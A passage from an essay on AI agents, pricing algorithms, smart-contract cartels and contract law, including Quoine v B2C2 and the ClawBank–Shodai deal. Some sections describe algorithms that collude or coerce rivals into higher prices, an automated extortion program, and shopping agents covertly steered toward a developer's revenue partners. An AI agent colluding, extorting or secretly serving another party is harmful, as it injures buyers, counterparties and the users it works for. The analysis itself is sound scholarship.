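*AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* objects that the practical relevance of Salcedo's result is controversial because it depends on each algorithm being able to "decode" the others while they stay unchanged. This is a good reason to doubt that the result describes most markets today. The objection would be weaker if deployers routinely published their agents' code and bound themselves not to change it, because those are the conditions Salcedo assumes.

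### Why matching is free

*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk 2022, forthcoming in *American Economic Review: Insights*) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which no one reads code. Each algorithm sets its price based only on the rival's current price. A seller who gets a chance to revise its algorithm can first test the rival's by trying each possible price and observing the response. Prices adjust so quickly that these tests cost almost nothing.

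If there are only two prices, high and low, there are only four algorithms: always high, always low, match the rival, and do the opposite of the rival. Suppose that the profits from each customer are those in the running table, where two high prices bring 2 each, two low prices bring 0 each, and a lone undercutter gets 3 while its rival loses 1. Both sellers start with "always low". The argument then runs as follows:

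1. B gets a chance to revise. It earns 0 against A's low price whether it keeps "always low" or switches to matching, so matching costs it nothing.
2. A gets a chance to revise. If B were still using "always low", A could earn 0 at best. Since B now matches, A can have two low prices and earn 0, or two high prices and earn 2. It switches to matching as well and starts with a high price.
3. Whichever seller revises next is facing an algorithm that matches. Cutting the price would bring 0 instead of 2, because the rival would follow almost at once.

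B can foresee this at step 1, so it switches. Competition breaks down for much the same reason that a player loses nothing by replacing an always-defect program with FairBot. But here the sellers take turns revising, so each can move first and count on the other to respond.

If a seller used "always high" instead of matching, its rival could switch to "always low" and earn 3 until the first seller revised. The first seller would then start matching, leaving both with 0 until the rival's next revision, when prices would go back up. A patient rival wouldn't switch, since 3 followed by 0 is worse than 2 followed by 2. An impatient one might, but both sellers would still end up at the high price.

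Lamba and Zhuk prove that with two prices, sellers either keep prices high permanently or take turns undercutting each other. Let x be the extra profit from undercutting, and y the loss from being undercut rather than competing, both divided by what each seller gains from high prices. Taking turns is possible only if y is less than x²/4, which is unusual. In the running table, x and y are both 1/2 and x²/4 is 1/16, so the high price is the only outcome, however often the sellers revise. The same is true for two standard models of demand.

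### More prices, and more memory

Real sellers have more than two prices to choose from, and the number of possible algorithms grows quickly with the number of prices, from 27 for three prices to 256 for four. Lamba and Zhuk can't list every equilibrium in these cases, but they show that both sellers always earn at least their competitive profit, and that at least one eventually earns close to its share of the monopoly profit or more.

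Suppose that each seller's sales are 1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (the rival's price), and that production costs nothing. Under ordinary competition, each charges 1 and earns 0.75. If they set prices jointly, each charges 2 and earns 1. Even if the sellers can choose only 1, 1.5 or 2, and care almost entirely about the present, the theorem guarantees one of them about 0.94. For patient sellers, the guarantee is almost exactly 1. The other seller may earn much less, because in some equilibria one seller earns more than half the monopoly profit and the other earns less than half.

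The size of the guarantee depends on how much weight a seller gives to profits after the next revision. Lamba and Zhuk measure this by

β = μ/(μ + r),

where μ is the average number of revisions a year and r is the interest rate. With five revisions a year and interest at 5%, β is 5/5.05, or about 0.99. They criticise Salcedo's theorem because it holds only as β approaches zero. Even a β of 0.5 would mean that each seller revised its algorithm about once in twenty years.

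Their own result has a different weakness. It covers only Markov equilibria, in which a seller responds to the rival's current algorithm and ignores everything that happened before. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, drop this restriction and calculate which outcomes are possible with the payoffs from Salcedo's two-day example. When β is 0.4, high prices are still the only outcome. When β is 0.85, many outcomes are possible, including ordinary competition. At 5% interest, a β of 0.4 means one revision in thirty years, so the realistic case is 0.85, where competition can survive.

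Lamba and Zhuk reply that this kind of competition is implausible. For it to last, a seller that tried matching would have to regret the switch. In the sequence they calculate, the sellers would have to respond by choosing "always low" thirteen times, then "always high", "always low", "always high", "always low" twice and "always high" ten times. No real seller would expect a rival to do that. This is a fair argument against that equilibrium, but it means collusion is inevitable only if sellers keep their reasoning simple.

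The model is also simplified in other ways. It has only two sellers, whose algorithms have no memory. Profits depend only on the prices at which the algorithms settle, and when there are many possible prices, the model rules out endless cycles. Lamba and Zhuk expect similar results for algorithms with a little memory, but admit that a more complicated algorithm could be expensive to learn by experiment. Disclosing the code would remove that expense, so disclosure could make collusion easier in this case.

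### One fast seller

In the models so far, both sellers look ahead. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that one forward-looking seller is enough to raise prices. Only one of the two firms in its model has an algorithm, which reacts to the rival within a pricing period and is seldom changed. The rival sets one price per period and cares only about that period's profit, so it can't take part in the usual kind of collusion, which depends on fear of future punishment.

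Their example uses the market described above:

| Algorithm's advantage | Algorithmic firm's price | Rival's price | Algorithmic firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| (Perfect cartel) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The earlier *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* covers the case with speed alone. The slower firm knows that its rival will respond to whatever it does, so it has less to gain from a low price. Speed or commitment alone does little harm, but together they roughly double both firms' prices.

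The algorithm that achieves this charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges any other price p, the algorithm immediately switches to (2 + p)/3, which is the most profitable reply. The rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14, to which the algorithm responds with 1.05. The rival then earns a profit of 0.76, the same as it earns at 2.15, so it gains nothing by charging a different price.

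Commitment matters because the algorithm's owner is also tempted to undercut. If the rival charges 2.15, the owner could cut its own price to 1.38 and earn about 1.44 instead of 1.21. A rival that expected this would never charge 2.15.

Brown and MacKay call this coercion. It is hard to see it as cooperation, because the rival earns barely more than it would under competition, while the algorithmic firm earns more than it would in a cartel. Buyers can end up worse off than if the two firms had colluded. The rival doesn't have to understand the algorithm. In one variation, the rival ignores the other firm and adjusts its price in whichever direction has been raising its profit, and the algorithm can still push that price above the competitive level.

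This suggests limiting how much faster one seller can be than another, regardless of whether the firms have talked. If both could change prices only at the same moments, prices in the example would fall back to 1.14 and 1.05. An online marketplace could impose such a limit, since it controls how often its sellers can update prices. However, Brown and MacKay point out that a marketplace that puts its sellers' profits first has a reason to let some of them have fast, committed algorithms. Lamba and Zhuk's sellers are already equally fast, so a restriction would have to slow both down.

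Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues, quoted by Lamba and Zhuk, found that algorithmic pricing raised margins at German petrol stations only when they had competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. If the software were just better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well. Byrne and colleagues, cited by Brown and MacKay, studied a legal settlement that left one petrol retailer unable to observe and answer its rivals' prices quickly. They found that differences in pricing speed raised prices, so a restriction that slows only one firm may raise prices too.

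Thibault Schrepel, a competition lawyer at Utrecht University, thinks algorithmic collusion gets too much attention. In *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*, Schrepel complains that nobody has measured how often it happens. A search for American cases that mentioned both algorithms and the main law against price-fixing found only 13, and hardly any of them were about algorithmic collusion. Schrepel calls such collusion "old wine in new bottles" and trusts lawyers to work out who is liable.

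The petrol stations now supply some of the missing evidence, though they don't show how common the problem is. The comparison with old wine fits a cartel that uses software to carry out a deal its members have already made. It fits less well when each firm picks its algorithm alone and there is no deal to find. (Whether the law could treat this as an agreement is a separate question.)

### A cartel that enforces itself

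Schrepel is far more worried about blockchains. Game theorists call a game cooperative if the players can make binding agreements and non-cooperative if they can't. No court will enforce an ordinary cartel's agreement, so its members are in a non-cooperative game and must rely on trust and the threat of a price war. In *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, Schrepel (2019) argues that a smart contract can make the game cooperative because no member can change the contract's terms.

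In one of his examples, five food distributors agree on prices and record every sale on a blockchain. If one of them sells at 20% below the agreed price for more than a week, the contract expels it. A milder version charges the offender higher fees, which gives it a reason to return to the agreed price. The distributors could also use the deposits described earlier, since a smart contract would enforce them even though the agreement is illegal.

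The contract still needs a way to identify cheaters, since a distributor could record the agreed price and give the customer a secret rebate. Schrepel's partial answer is a rule that reacts when a member's sales rise by more than 30%, on the assumption that the member is discounting secretly. But sales can also rise because a firm has a better product or a competitor's warehouse has burned down, and a cartel whose contract punishes honest members will not last long. Schrepel also cites evidence that cartels become less stable once they have punished a member. The method would work best where sales are entirely online and the contract has data on the whole transaction, as it might when AI agents trade with each other.

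Schrepel worries most about what this would do to leniency programmes, which offer a cartel member immunity or a lower fine for confessing and handing over evidence. The United States introduced one in 1978 and the European Commission in 1996, and competition authorities now depend on them. According to OECD figures quoted by Schrepel, leniency applications uncovered up to 80% of the EU's cartel cases and contributed to investigations behind more than 90% of American penalties.

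These programmes work by making cartel members suspicious of each other. Suppose two members each earn 2 if both stay silent. If only one confesses, it earns nothing and avoids a fine, while the other is fined 10. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and escaping the fine, so each expects to lose 5. Let q be the chance that the other member confesses. Staying silent is then worth 2(1 − q) − 10q, or 2 − 12q, and confessing is worth −5q. A member therefore does better by confessing if it thinks the chance of betrayal is above 2/7, or about 29%.

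A smart contract could lower q in several ways. If it makes cheating on price unprofitable, members quarrel less and have less reason to suspect each other. On a private blockchain, where the owner decides who can see what, the cartel can hide most of the records from each member, so that no member has much evidence to offer. The contract can also reduce nervous members' need to confess by letting them leave quietly. In one of Schrepel's examples, the contract removes a company from the cartel when it detects cheating, and a separate command destroys the shared data.

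Schrepel doesn't think fewer confessions are necessarily bad, because a cartel that dissolves itself has also stopped. This seems too relaxed, since with fewer confessions, buyers who overpaid would find it harder to claim compensation, and companies would have less to fear from starting the next cartel.

It should also reassure the authorities a little that a cartel would find it hard to build a contract that its members cannot alter but whose records they can delete when the police arrive. On a public blockchain, the evidence is as hard to alter as the contract. The participants appear under pseudonyms, but investigators who raid an office and find the right keys can link them to a complete record. Members of a private blockchain can delete the records, but whoever has the power to do so may also be able to rewrite the contract.

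In *Blockchain Code as Antitrust* (2020), Schrepel and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argue that blockchains can also serve the aims of competition law by spreading economic power more widely, particularly where the law does not reach. This weakens the case for restricting the technology as a whole, but not the case for acting against particular contracts.

In his article on algorithmic collusion, Schrepel acknowledges that nobody has measured how common blockchain cartels are. He wants authorities to study them now because he expects existing law to be mostly ineffective once they appear. The argument for acting early is therefore based on how hard such cartels would be to stop. The evidence of harm comes from pricing algorithms, which he considers unimportant.

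### Threats and the race to commit

Cartels harm people outside the deal, but commitments can also harm the other party to it, as they do the coerced rival in Brown and MacKay's model. The simplest case is extortion. Suppose A's agent can do 10 worth of damage to B's systems at a cost of 1 to A, and demands 4 to leave them alone. If B refuses, attacking would cost A 1 and gain it nothing, so B can ignore the threat. But suppose A has a program control the attack and launch it automatically unless the money arrives, and lets B read the code. B now has to choose between losing 4 and losing 10, so it pays, and A collects 4 without having to spend 1 on the attack.

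B can defend itself in the same way. If B has already shown that its agent cannot pay ransoms, A has no reason to make the threat, because A would lose 1 and gain nothing. The outcome depends on who commits first and whether the other side notices in time. If A sets up its program without checking whether B has already ruled out payment, and B has, the attack goes ahead, and A loses 1 and B loses 10.

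The same problem can arise between parties who mean each other no harm. Game theorists study it with the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose that two agents are negotiating over a shared resource, and each can yield or insist on the larger part:

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
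| **A insists** | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

An agent's best choice here depends on what the other agent does, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B insists, A does better to yield and get 1 than to insist and lose 5. So if A can visibly bind itself to insist before B chooses, B will yield and A will get 3. The same is true for B, so each has a reason to bind itself first. If both bind themselves to insist at the same time, each loses 5.

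If neither can see what the other is doing, then in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each insists with probability 1/7. Each then expects a payoff of about 1.86, less than the 2 each would get if both yielded, and both insist in about one game in 49.

Being able to read the other side's code was useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be a handicap here. If B reads A's program and finds that A will insist no matter what, B has to give way. But if B is known to commit without looking, A can't gain anything by committing first. The resulting commitment race is dangerous because it rewards agents for binding themselves early, before they know much about each other or what they are bargaining over. People in a hurry also commit early, but they can usually back down at the last moment, which committing through code is meant to make impossible.

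A more careful program can take away much of the prize for committing first. Suppose that B publishes a program that yields to anyone who yields. Against a program that insists, it insists with probability 1/8 and otherwise gives way. An opponent who insists then expects

(7/8) × 3 − (1/8) × 5 = 2,

which is no more than it would get by yielding. This is the mild punishment that Oesterheld recommends for greedy opponents, applied to a game in which punishment is expensive. It works only if the other side reads B's program before committing. If the other side has already bound itself to insist, B expects just 0.25 and there is a one in eight chance of a collision.

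Rules could also slow the race down. A compulsory delay before a commitment takes effect would give each side time to read the other's commitment. A way to interrupt the program, which the EU's Data Act requires for some smart contracts, would help if a payment went to the wrong place or an agent misread the situation. But being able to interrupt a program weakens promises as well as threats. A ban on irrevocable commitments would hamper extortionists and would also prevent their victims from proving that they can't pay.

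## The case for existing law: the agent is a tool and its deployer is bound

People who think existing law is enough start from the fact that somebody wrote the extortion program in the last section and somebody chose each pricing algorithm. Courts were settling disputes about machines that make deals long before AI agents existed, and they looked for the person behind the machine. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court had to decide when a driver had made a contract at an automatic car park. Lord Denning remarked that the driver could swear at the ticket machine and it would be unmoved, but nobody doubted that the other party to the contract was the company that ran the car park.

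If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, an agent's deal binds its deployer, and courts can enforce or undo it under existing rules.

### A tool, however capable

Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, makes this argument in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under their control. An agent owes the principal loyalty and may have to pay for losses, which requires assets. Software can't consent and owns nothing. DeMott therefore describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". It is nobody's agent in the legal sense, even if it can work unsupervised.

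In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) reviews DeMott's article and mostly agrees with it. Mik adds that software gains legal personality only if a legislature grants it, however complicated the software becomes.

Classifying the agent as a tool helps the other party to a deal. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the principal can sometimes refuse to honour the deal. The other party usually responds by arguing apparent authority, meaning that the principal made it look as if the agent had permission. A tool has no authority to exceed, so its deployer can't get out of the deal by pointing out that the software ignored its instructions.

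DeMott thinks apparent authority could still be useful by analogy when a company presents a tool to customers as able to act on its behalf. Mik objects that if the agent is a tool, its user is already liable and the doctrine adds nothing. Mik also objects that the doctrine depends on what the customer believed, and a customer chatting with a shop's bot may not think of the bot and the shop as separate. When two AI agents deal with each other, there may be no customer watching to form such a belief.

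In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger. The chatbot had said that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the case doesn't show that a chatbot's promise is a contract.

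Another problem with treating AI agents as legal agents is that the law generally assumes a principal knows whatever relevant facts the agent knows. DeMott points out that a deployer might then be deemed to know everything its AI agent had processed. She sees some advantage in this because it could "simplify litigation". Mik is more cautious, since lawyers developed the rule for human brains and it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows" from its weights. The problem becomes more pressing when agents read each other's code.

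### Contracts that no person reads

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has enacted. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The Act uses "electronic agent" for any program that acts without human review, which is the kind of label DeMott worries about. The drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool and base the intention a contract requires on the way people program and use it. The comments also discuss future software that can act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" when such software arrives.

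The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A contract can't be denied legal effect just because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The Act contains no test for deciding when they are attributable.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tried to fill this gap with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 for states to copy into their own law. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. The rules apply whether or not a system's output is predictable.

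Article 7 determines whose action a system's action is. The parties can agree on a procedure for settling this, for example by accepting a trading platform's rules. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. A judge might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action can be the user's even if they didn't know about the particular step, and they can't disown it merely because they didn't expect it.

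That doesn't mean the user must always live with the result. The ordinary law of mistake still applies, and UNCITRAL also offers states an optional Article 8, which lets a user disown an action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Suppose a shop's agent unexpectedly sells a $100 lamp for $1. The buyer should realise something has gone wrong, so the shop can probably refuse to deliver. If the agent sells the lamp for $50, the buyer may well think there is a sale on, and the shop has to honour the price.

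No state appears to have adopted the Model Law, although the evidence is not conclusive. In a note on the status of its texts, UNCITRAL (2025) recorded no enactments during 2024. Its overview of model laws, issued on 1 September 2026, has no column for the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2026), but it also omits two older model laws on insolvency, so an enactment could be missing. For comparison, legislation in 87 states draws on the commission's 1996 model law on electronic commerce.

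The closest recent statute is *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* of Mauritius, which provides that a contract between two automated systems is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it. The amendments don't mention the Model Law and use the vocabulary of an older, 2005 UN convention. They have no counterpart to Article 7 or Article 8, and they take effect only on dates that the government proclaims. More states may follow, because the Commonwealth adopted its own model law in September 2025 to help members enact the newer UN texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

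The lack of adoptions of Article 8 matters less than it might seem. UNCITRAL made the article optional because its members assumed that existing law could already deal with unexpected outputs, and some feared that a special rule would interfere with that law.

### When a smart contract is also a contract

A smart contract isn't automatically a contract in law. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in *Smart Legal Contracts* (2021) that English law could handle contracts made in code without a new statute. The usual tests apply: the parties must agree, each must give something in exchange, the terms must be certain enough to enforce, and the parties must intend to create legal relations.

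If two companies' agents each lock a deposit of 1.5 in a smart contract, to be forfeited by whoever defects, a court would probably find a contract, because each company is making a promise in exchange for the other's in a business setting. But a company that publishes its agent's code for anyone to read may have made a credible commitment without making a contract. Under the Mauritian amendments, for instance, a proposal open to everyone online is only an invitation to make offers, unless its author clearly intends to be bound. If the company changed the code before anyone dealt with it, there would then be no contract to enforce.

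Even if there is a contract, its code may not match what the parties intended. The Law Commission distinguished contracts written in ordinary language that a program carries out, contracts written partly in code, and contracts that exist only in code. In the first kind, the ordinary-language terms prevail over the code. If the written agreement sets the penalty at 1.5 and the program takes 15, the party who lost the money can claim back 13.5. UNCITRAL makes the same distinction, noting that code often only performs terms the parties set out elsewhere.

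Article 6 of the Model Law would stop a court from rejecting a contract simply because its terms are in code, but contracts that exist only in code are harder to interpret. The Law Commission suggested asking what a reasonable person who understands code would take the code to mean, which may differ from what the program did. If both parties meant the penalty to be 1.5 and the programmer typed 15, a court can also correct the terms to match what they had agreed.

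When only one party was mistaken, that party is harder to help. English and Singaporean law generally hold people to a bad bargain unless the other side knew about the mistake or behaved unconscionably. If programs made the bargain, it isn't obvious who could have known about the mistake.

### Quoine v B2C2

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm that used a program to place buy and sell orders on it. On 19 April 2017, the program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, or roughly 10 bitcoin each. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received around 250 times what the ether was worth.

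Several programs contributed to this result. Quoine normally placed many of the exchange's orders itself, through a program that copied prices from other markets. After Quoine changed some passwords without updating all of its systems, that program stopped receiving data and placed no new orders in the market for ether and bitcoin. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading on borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

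B2C2 had the best price available. Maxime Boonen, who had designed most of B2C2's software, had programmed a fallback: when the software couldn't get enough market data, it would offer to sell ether at 10 bitcoin, a price so high that B2C2 could hardly lose. The exchange matched the two customers' orders with that offer and credited the bitcoin to B2C2 without anyone looking at the trades.

Quoine's chief technology officer noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine replied that the trades were void for mistake because no sane buyer would have paid that price and B2C2 must have known it.

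All of this depended on what B2C2 knew, but nobody there knew about the trades when they happened. The majority of four judges therefore looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that nobody would ever accept the price of 10 bitcoin except by mistake, and whether he set it to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he set it to protect his firm, and the majority accepted this. They also thought the two customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because the customers were wrong about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the trade.

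Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, but it succeeded in overturning a finding that it held the coins on trust for B2C2. That left B2C2 with a claim for damages.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought a court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning the circumstances of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he thought it would be unfair to let B2C2 keep the money just because it had left the trading to a computer. On this approach, a firm must return a windfall from an automated decision if it would have had to return it had a person been watching.

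The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, since a price set in advance for an honest reason will stand. Mance's rule seems fairer in this case, and Article 8 looks closer to it because the article's test is what someone in the other party's position should have known. But Mance's rule also makes every surprising trade easier to challenge, which weakens agents' commitments.

For AI agents, the main difficulty is that both courts considered deterministic programs, which do exactly what their programmers wrote. The trial judge expressly left open the case of a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. An agent built on a neural network has no equivalent of Boonen, because neither the developer who trained the model nor the deployer who gave it instructions chose the price.

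Now suppose that the agents can read each other's code. A's agent finds a bug in B's agent that will make B pay twice, and agrees to a deal that triggers it. No human at A ever looks. If only the programmer's knowledge counts, A didn't know about the bug and has a good chance of keeping the money. If the court asks what a reasonable person would have concluded from what the agent read, or treats A as knowing whatever its agent knows, A has to give the money back. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation, but dropped it and left the question to judges. So A and B have a contract under existing law, but it is still uncertain whether B can get out of it.

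### The ClawBank and Shodai contract

On 18 June 2026, ClawBank and Shodai announced a contract that they said AI agents had negotiated and signed by themselves. ClawBank sets up companies, bank accounts and digital wallets for AI agents, and Shodai turns agreements into smart contracts. According to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian*, ClawBank's agents settled the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms of a single-milestone deal to supply a logo. They signed through an ordinary e-signature service and linked the document to a smart contract on Shodai's system. The document was a Ricardian contract, which combines legal prose with machine-readable data.

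ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, denied that it was a scripted demonstration, saying, "I gave them one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something." iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026) also attributes the account to the two companies, so the evidence that no human helped comes from the firms selling the service.

A longer article, *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, adds that both agents were incorporated in Ohio and that the signed document contains the smart contract's address. Payment is supposed to follow automatically once the buyer accepts the work. This article and Unchained's describe the signature and the link to a program in some detail, but neither gives the price or any record that the logo was delivered or paid for. The claim that the agents "executed" the contract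 is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean that they signed it, as a lawyer would use the word, or that its code ran, as a programmer would.

On the existing-law view, the legal analysis is fairly routine. An "incorporated AI agent" is a company that conducts its business through a program. The parties to the contract are the two Ohio companies, which used the programs to negotiate and sign it. Ohio has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, so the contract can be valid even if no human read it. Anyone enforcing it would still need to show that each company had adopted its program's signature as its own.

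*ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* asks whom to sue if one side breaks the contract, and whether upgrading the model between negotiation and performance would change the counterparty. The party to sue is the company that deployed the agent. That company is also the counterparty, and upgrading its model no more changes this than replacing its sales staff would. The paper also asks which court would hear a dispute between companies in different places when the blockchain's computers are in a third. Businesses usually settle this by naming a court in the contract, and the prose half of a Ricardian contract has room for such a clause.

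The deal is weaker evidence about trust, because both agents belonged to ClawBank and the same person gave them their task. If the same people also own both companies, cheating would only move money from one of their companies to the other. The commitment devices in the earlier sections are for players who can gain at each other's expense.

### Deals that the deployer never foresaw

Attribution rules put the risk of an agent's unexpected behavior on its deployer. This is reasonable when the deployer chose the software and can test it, and it gives the other party a promise it can rely on. This allocation of risk becomes harder to justify as agents do more. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may fail when AI agents make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

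An agent can also repeat a mistake far more often than a human sales assistant, who might undercharge a few dozen customers after misreading a price list. An agent that sells a $100 lamp for $50 might do so 50,000 times overnight and cost its deployer $2.5 million. Article 8 wouldn't help, because each buyer could reasonably have believed the lamp was on sale. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) expects class actions over errors like this, along with trouble proving what an agent agreed to. It adds that a company may also be bound through ratification, which means accepting a deal after the fact. A deployer who discovers an unwanted purchase and keeps the goods may find it hard to reject the contract later.

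Another problem is that the deployer isn't the only person who shapes an agent's behaviour. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law currently lacks adequate tools for such hidden influences, though she would adapt it rather than abandon it. Under the tool theory, the user still owes the shop the price and may have a claim against the developer. But the Model Law doesn't deal with that claim, and a user who doesn't know about the hidden instructions is unlikely to bring it.

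Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, think much of this is a software design problem. In *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai 2025), they observed that researchers in both their fields worry about agents with incomplete instructions. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl 2026), they treat agency law as a list of harms and look for ways to avoid them in code. They agree with DeMott that an AI agent is software, so they see little point in disciplining it with rewards and penalties meant for people.

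Their main example is the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. An agent that mistakenly tries to order a thousand pizzas, as some writers fear, can only send a request, and the pizza company's server controls how that request is handled. The server can limit the size of an order or require the customer to confirm it. These checks can stop the order before it goes through, whereas a human agent who goes too far may face a lawsuit afterwards.

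Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users and to avoid conflicts of interest, goals they find missing from current work on aligning AI systems with human values. Such training would correct the biased shopping agent, if its developer is willing to give up the revenue. Finally, they suggest that agents explain their actions after a mistake and also beforehand, so that users can step in to prevent one.

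These measures suit ordinary online shopping, where a business controls the server and wants to avoid absurd orders. They would be less effective for an agent that commits itself through a public blockchain, which will process any valid transaction the sender can pay for. The deployer would then have to put the limits in the agent's own wallet, such as a maximum payment or a second signature for large sums. Asking for an explanation first also takes time, and a deployer in a commitment race may not want to wait.

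### Code that keeps running after the court has ruled

A program on a blockchain may keep running despite a court order, but a court can often remedy the result by giving orders to the people involved. If a smart contract pays the wrong party, a judge can order the recipient to pay the money back. The Law Commission thought that courts could do practical justice this way, by having the parties make a second blockchain transaction equal and opposite to the first.

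This could even weaken a cartel. Suppose the five food distributors in Schrepel's example have locked up deposits, and the smart contract transfers a cheat's deposit to the other four. A court rules that their agreement is void, but nobody can switch the contract off. If the court also orders members to repay any deposit they receive, a member can cut its prices, lose its deposit and get it back, so the contract no longer deters cheating even though it still runs.

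The remedy fails if there is nobody to give the money back. The cartel's contract could send a forfeited deposit to an address that no one controls, which would punish the cheat without enriching another member. The court could still fine the distributors or order them to compensate each other, but it couldn't recover the coins. An order to repay also doesn't help the victim of the extortion program from the last section if the harm is an attack on the victim's computers. A judge can rule the demand unlawful and award damages, but the attack will already have happened.

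American authorities faced a version of this problem with Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that people used to hide where their cryptocurrency came from. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. In *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the unalterable contracts were not property that the Treasury could block, partly because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. That left no owner whom a court could order to act, though authorities could still pursue people who built or used the service.

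### A deployer whom nobody can find

All these answers assume that the injured party can identify the deployer, as a customer of Air Canada can. Suing is much harder when nobody knows who controls the agent and it disappears within hours of first appearing, after taking a payment.

Courts can act even when nobody can identify the wrongdoer. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an English insurer had paid a ransom of about $950,000 in bitcoin after hackers locked a client's computers. Investigators traced 96 of the coins to an account at Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange. The High Court treated the coins as property and granted an injunction over them, although nobody knew who the hackers were. The injunction worked because the coins had reached a business that a court could order to freeze them and disclose the account holder. If they had stayed in a private wallet, the injunction would not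 have recovered the money.

A claimant who finds the deployer may still not be paid. If the deployer is a company set up for a single agent, it may have no money by the time of the trial, and its owners usually don't have to pay its debts. The ClawBank model makes such companies easier to create, so it can leave claimants with a defendant that cannot pay.

A cautious trader can deal with part of this in advance by refusing to do business with an agent unless somebody identifiable has accepted liability for it. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a technical format for agent contracts that requires both sides to sign a liability term and carries that term through to subcontractors. The proposal is one independent author's experimental draft, and a signature from a company with no assets would be worth little under it too. The trader would still want a deposit, or a reliable way to check who is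 behind the agent and what they own.

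## The case for new institutions: legal entities and shared systems for agents

Without a common register, every trader who wants to know who is behind an agent, and what they own, has to investigate separately. If 100 agents all want to deal with each other, each has to check the deployer, money and terms of the other 99, which makes 9,900 checks. With a common register, each agent is checked once and the other 99 look up the result.

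Companies already work roughly like this. Few suppliers investigate a company's shareholders before selling to it, because a public register shows that the company exists and where to send legal documents. People who want new institutions for agents would extend the idea to an agent's money, its records and the terms it has accepted. Their strongest argument is that this would help honest deployers. Strangers can't tell an honest new agent from a fraudulent one, and a court can help only after something has gone wrong. A check that a fraudster would struggle to pass gives strangers a reason to trust the honest agent beforehand.

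### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The most detailed plan comes from Delaware, the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). In July 2025 the governor signed *HJR 7* (Delaware General Assembly, 2025), a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox for agents, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. Delaware News, the state's press service, expected draft legislation by January 2026, and a draft appeared in June.

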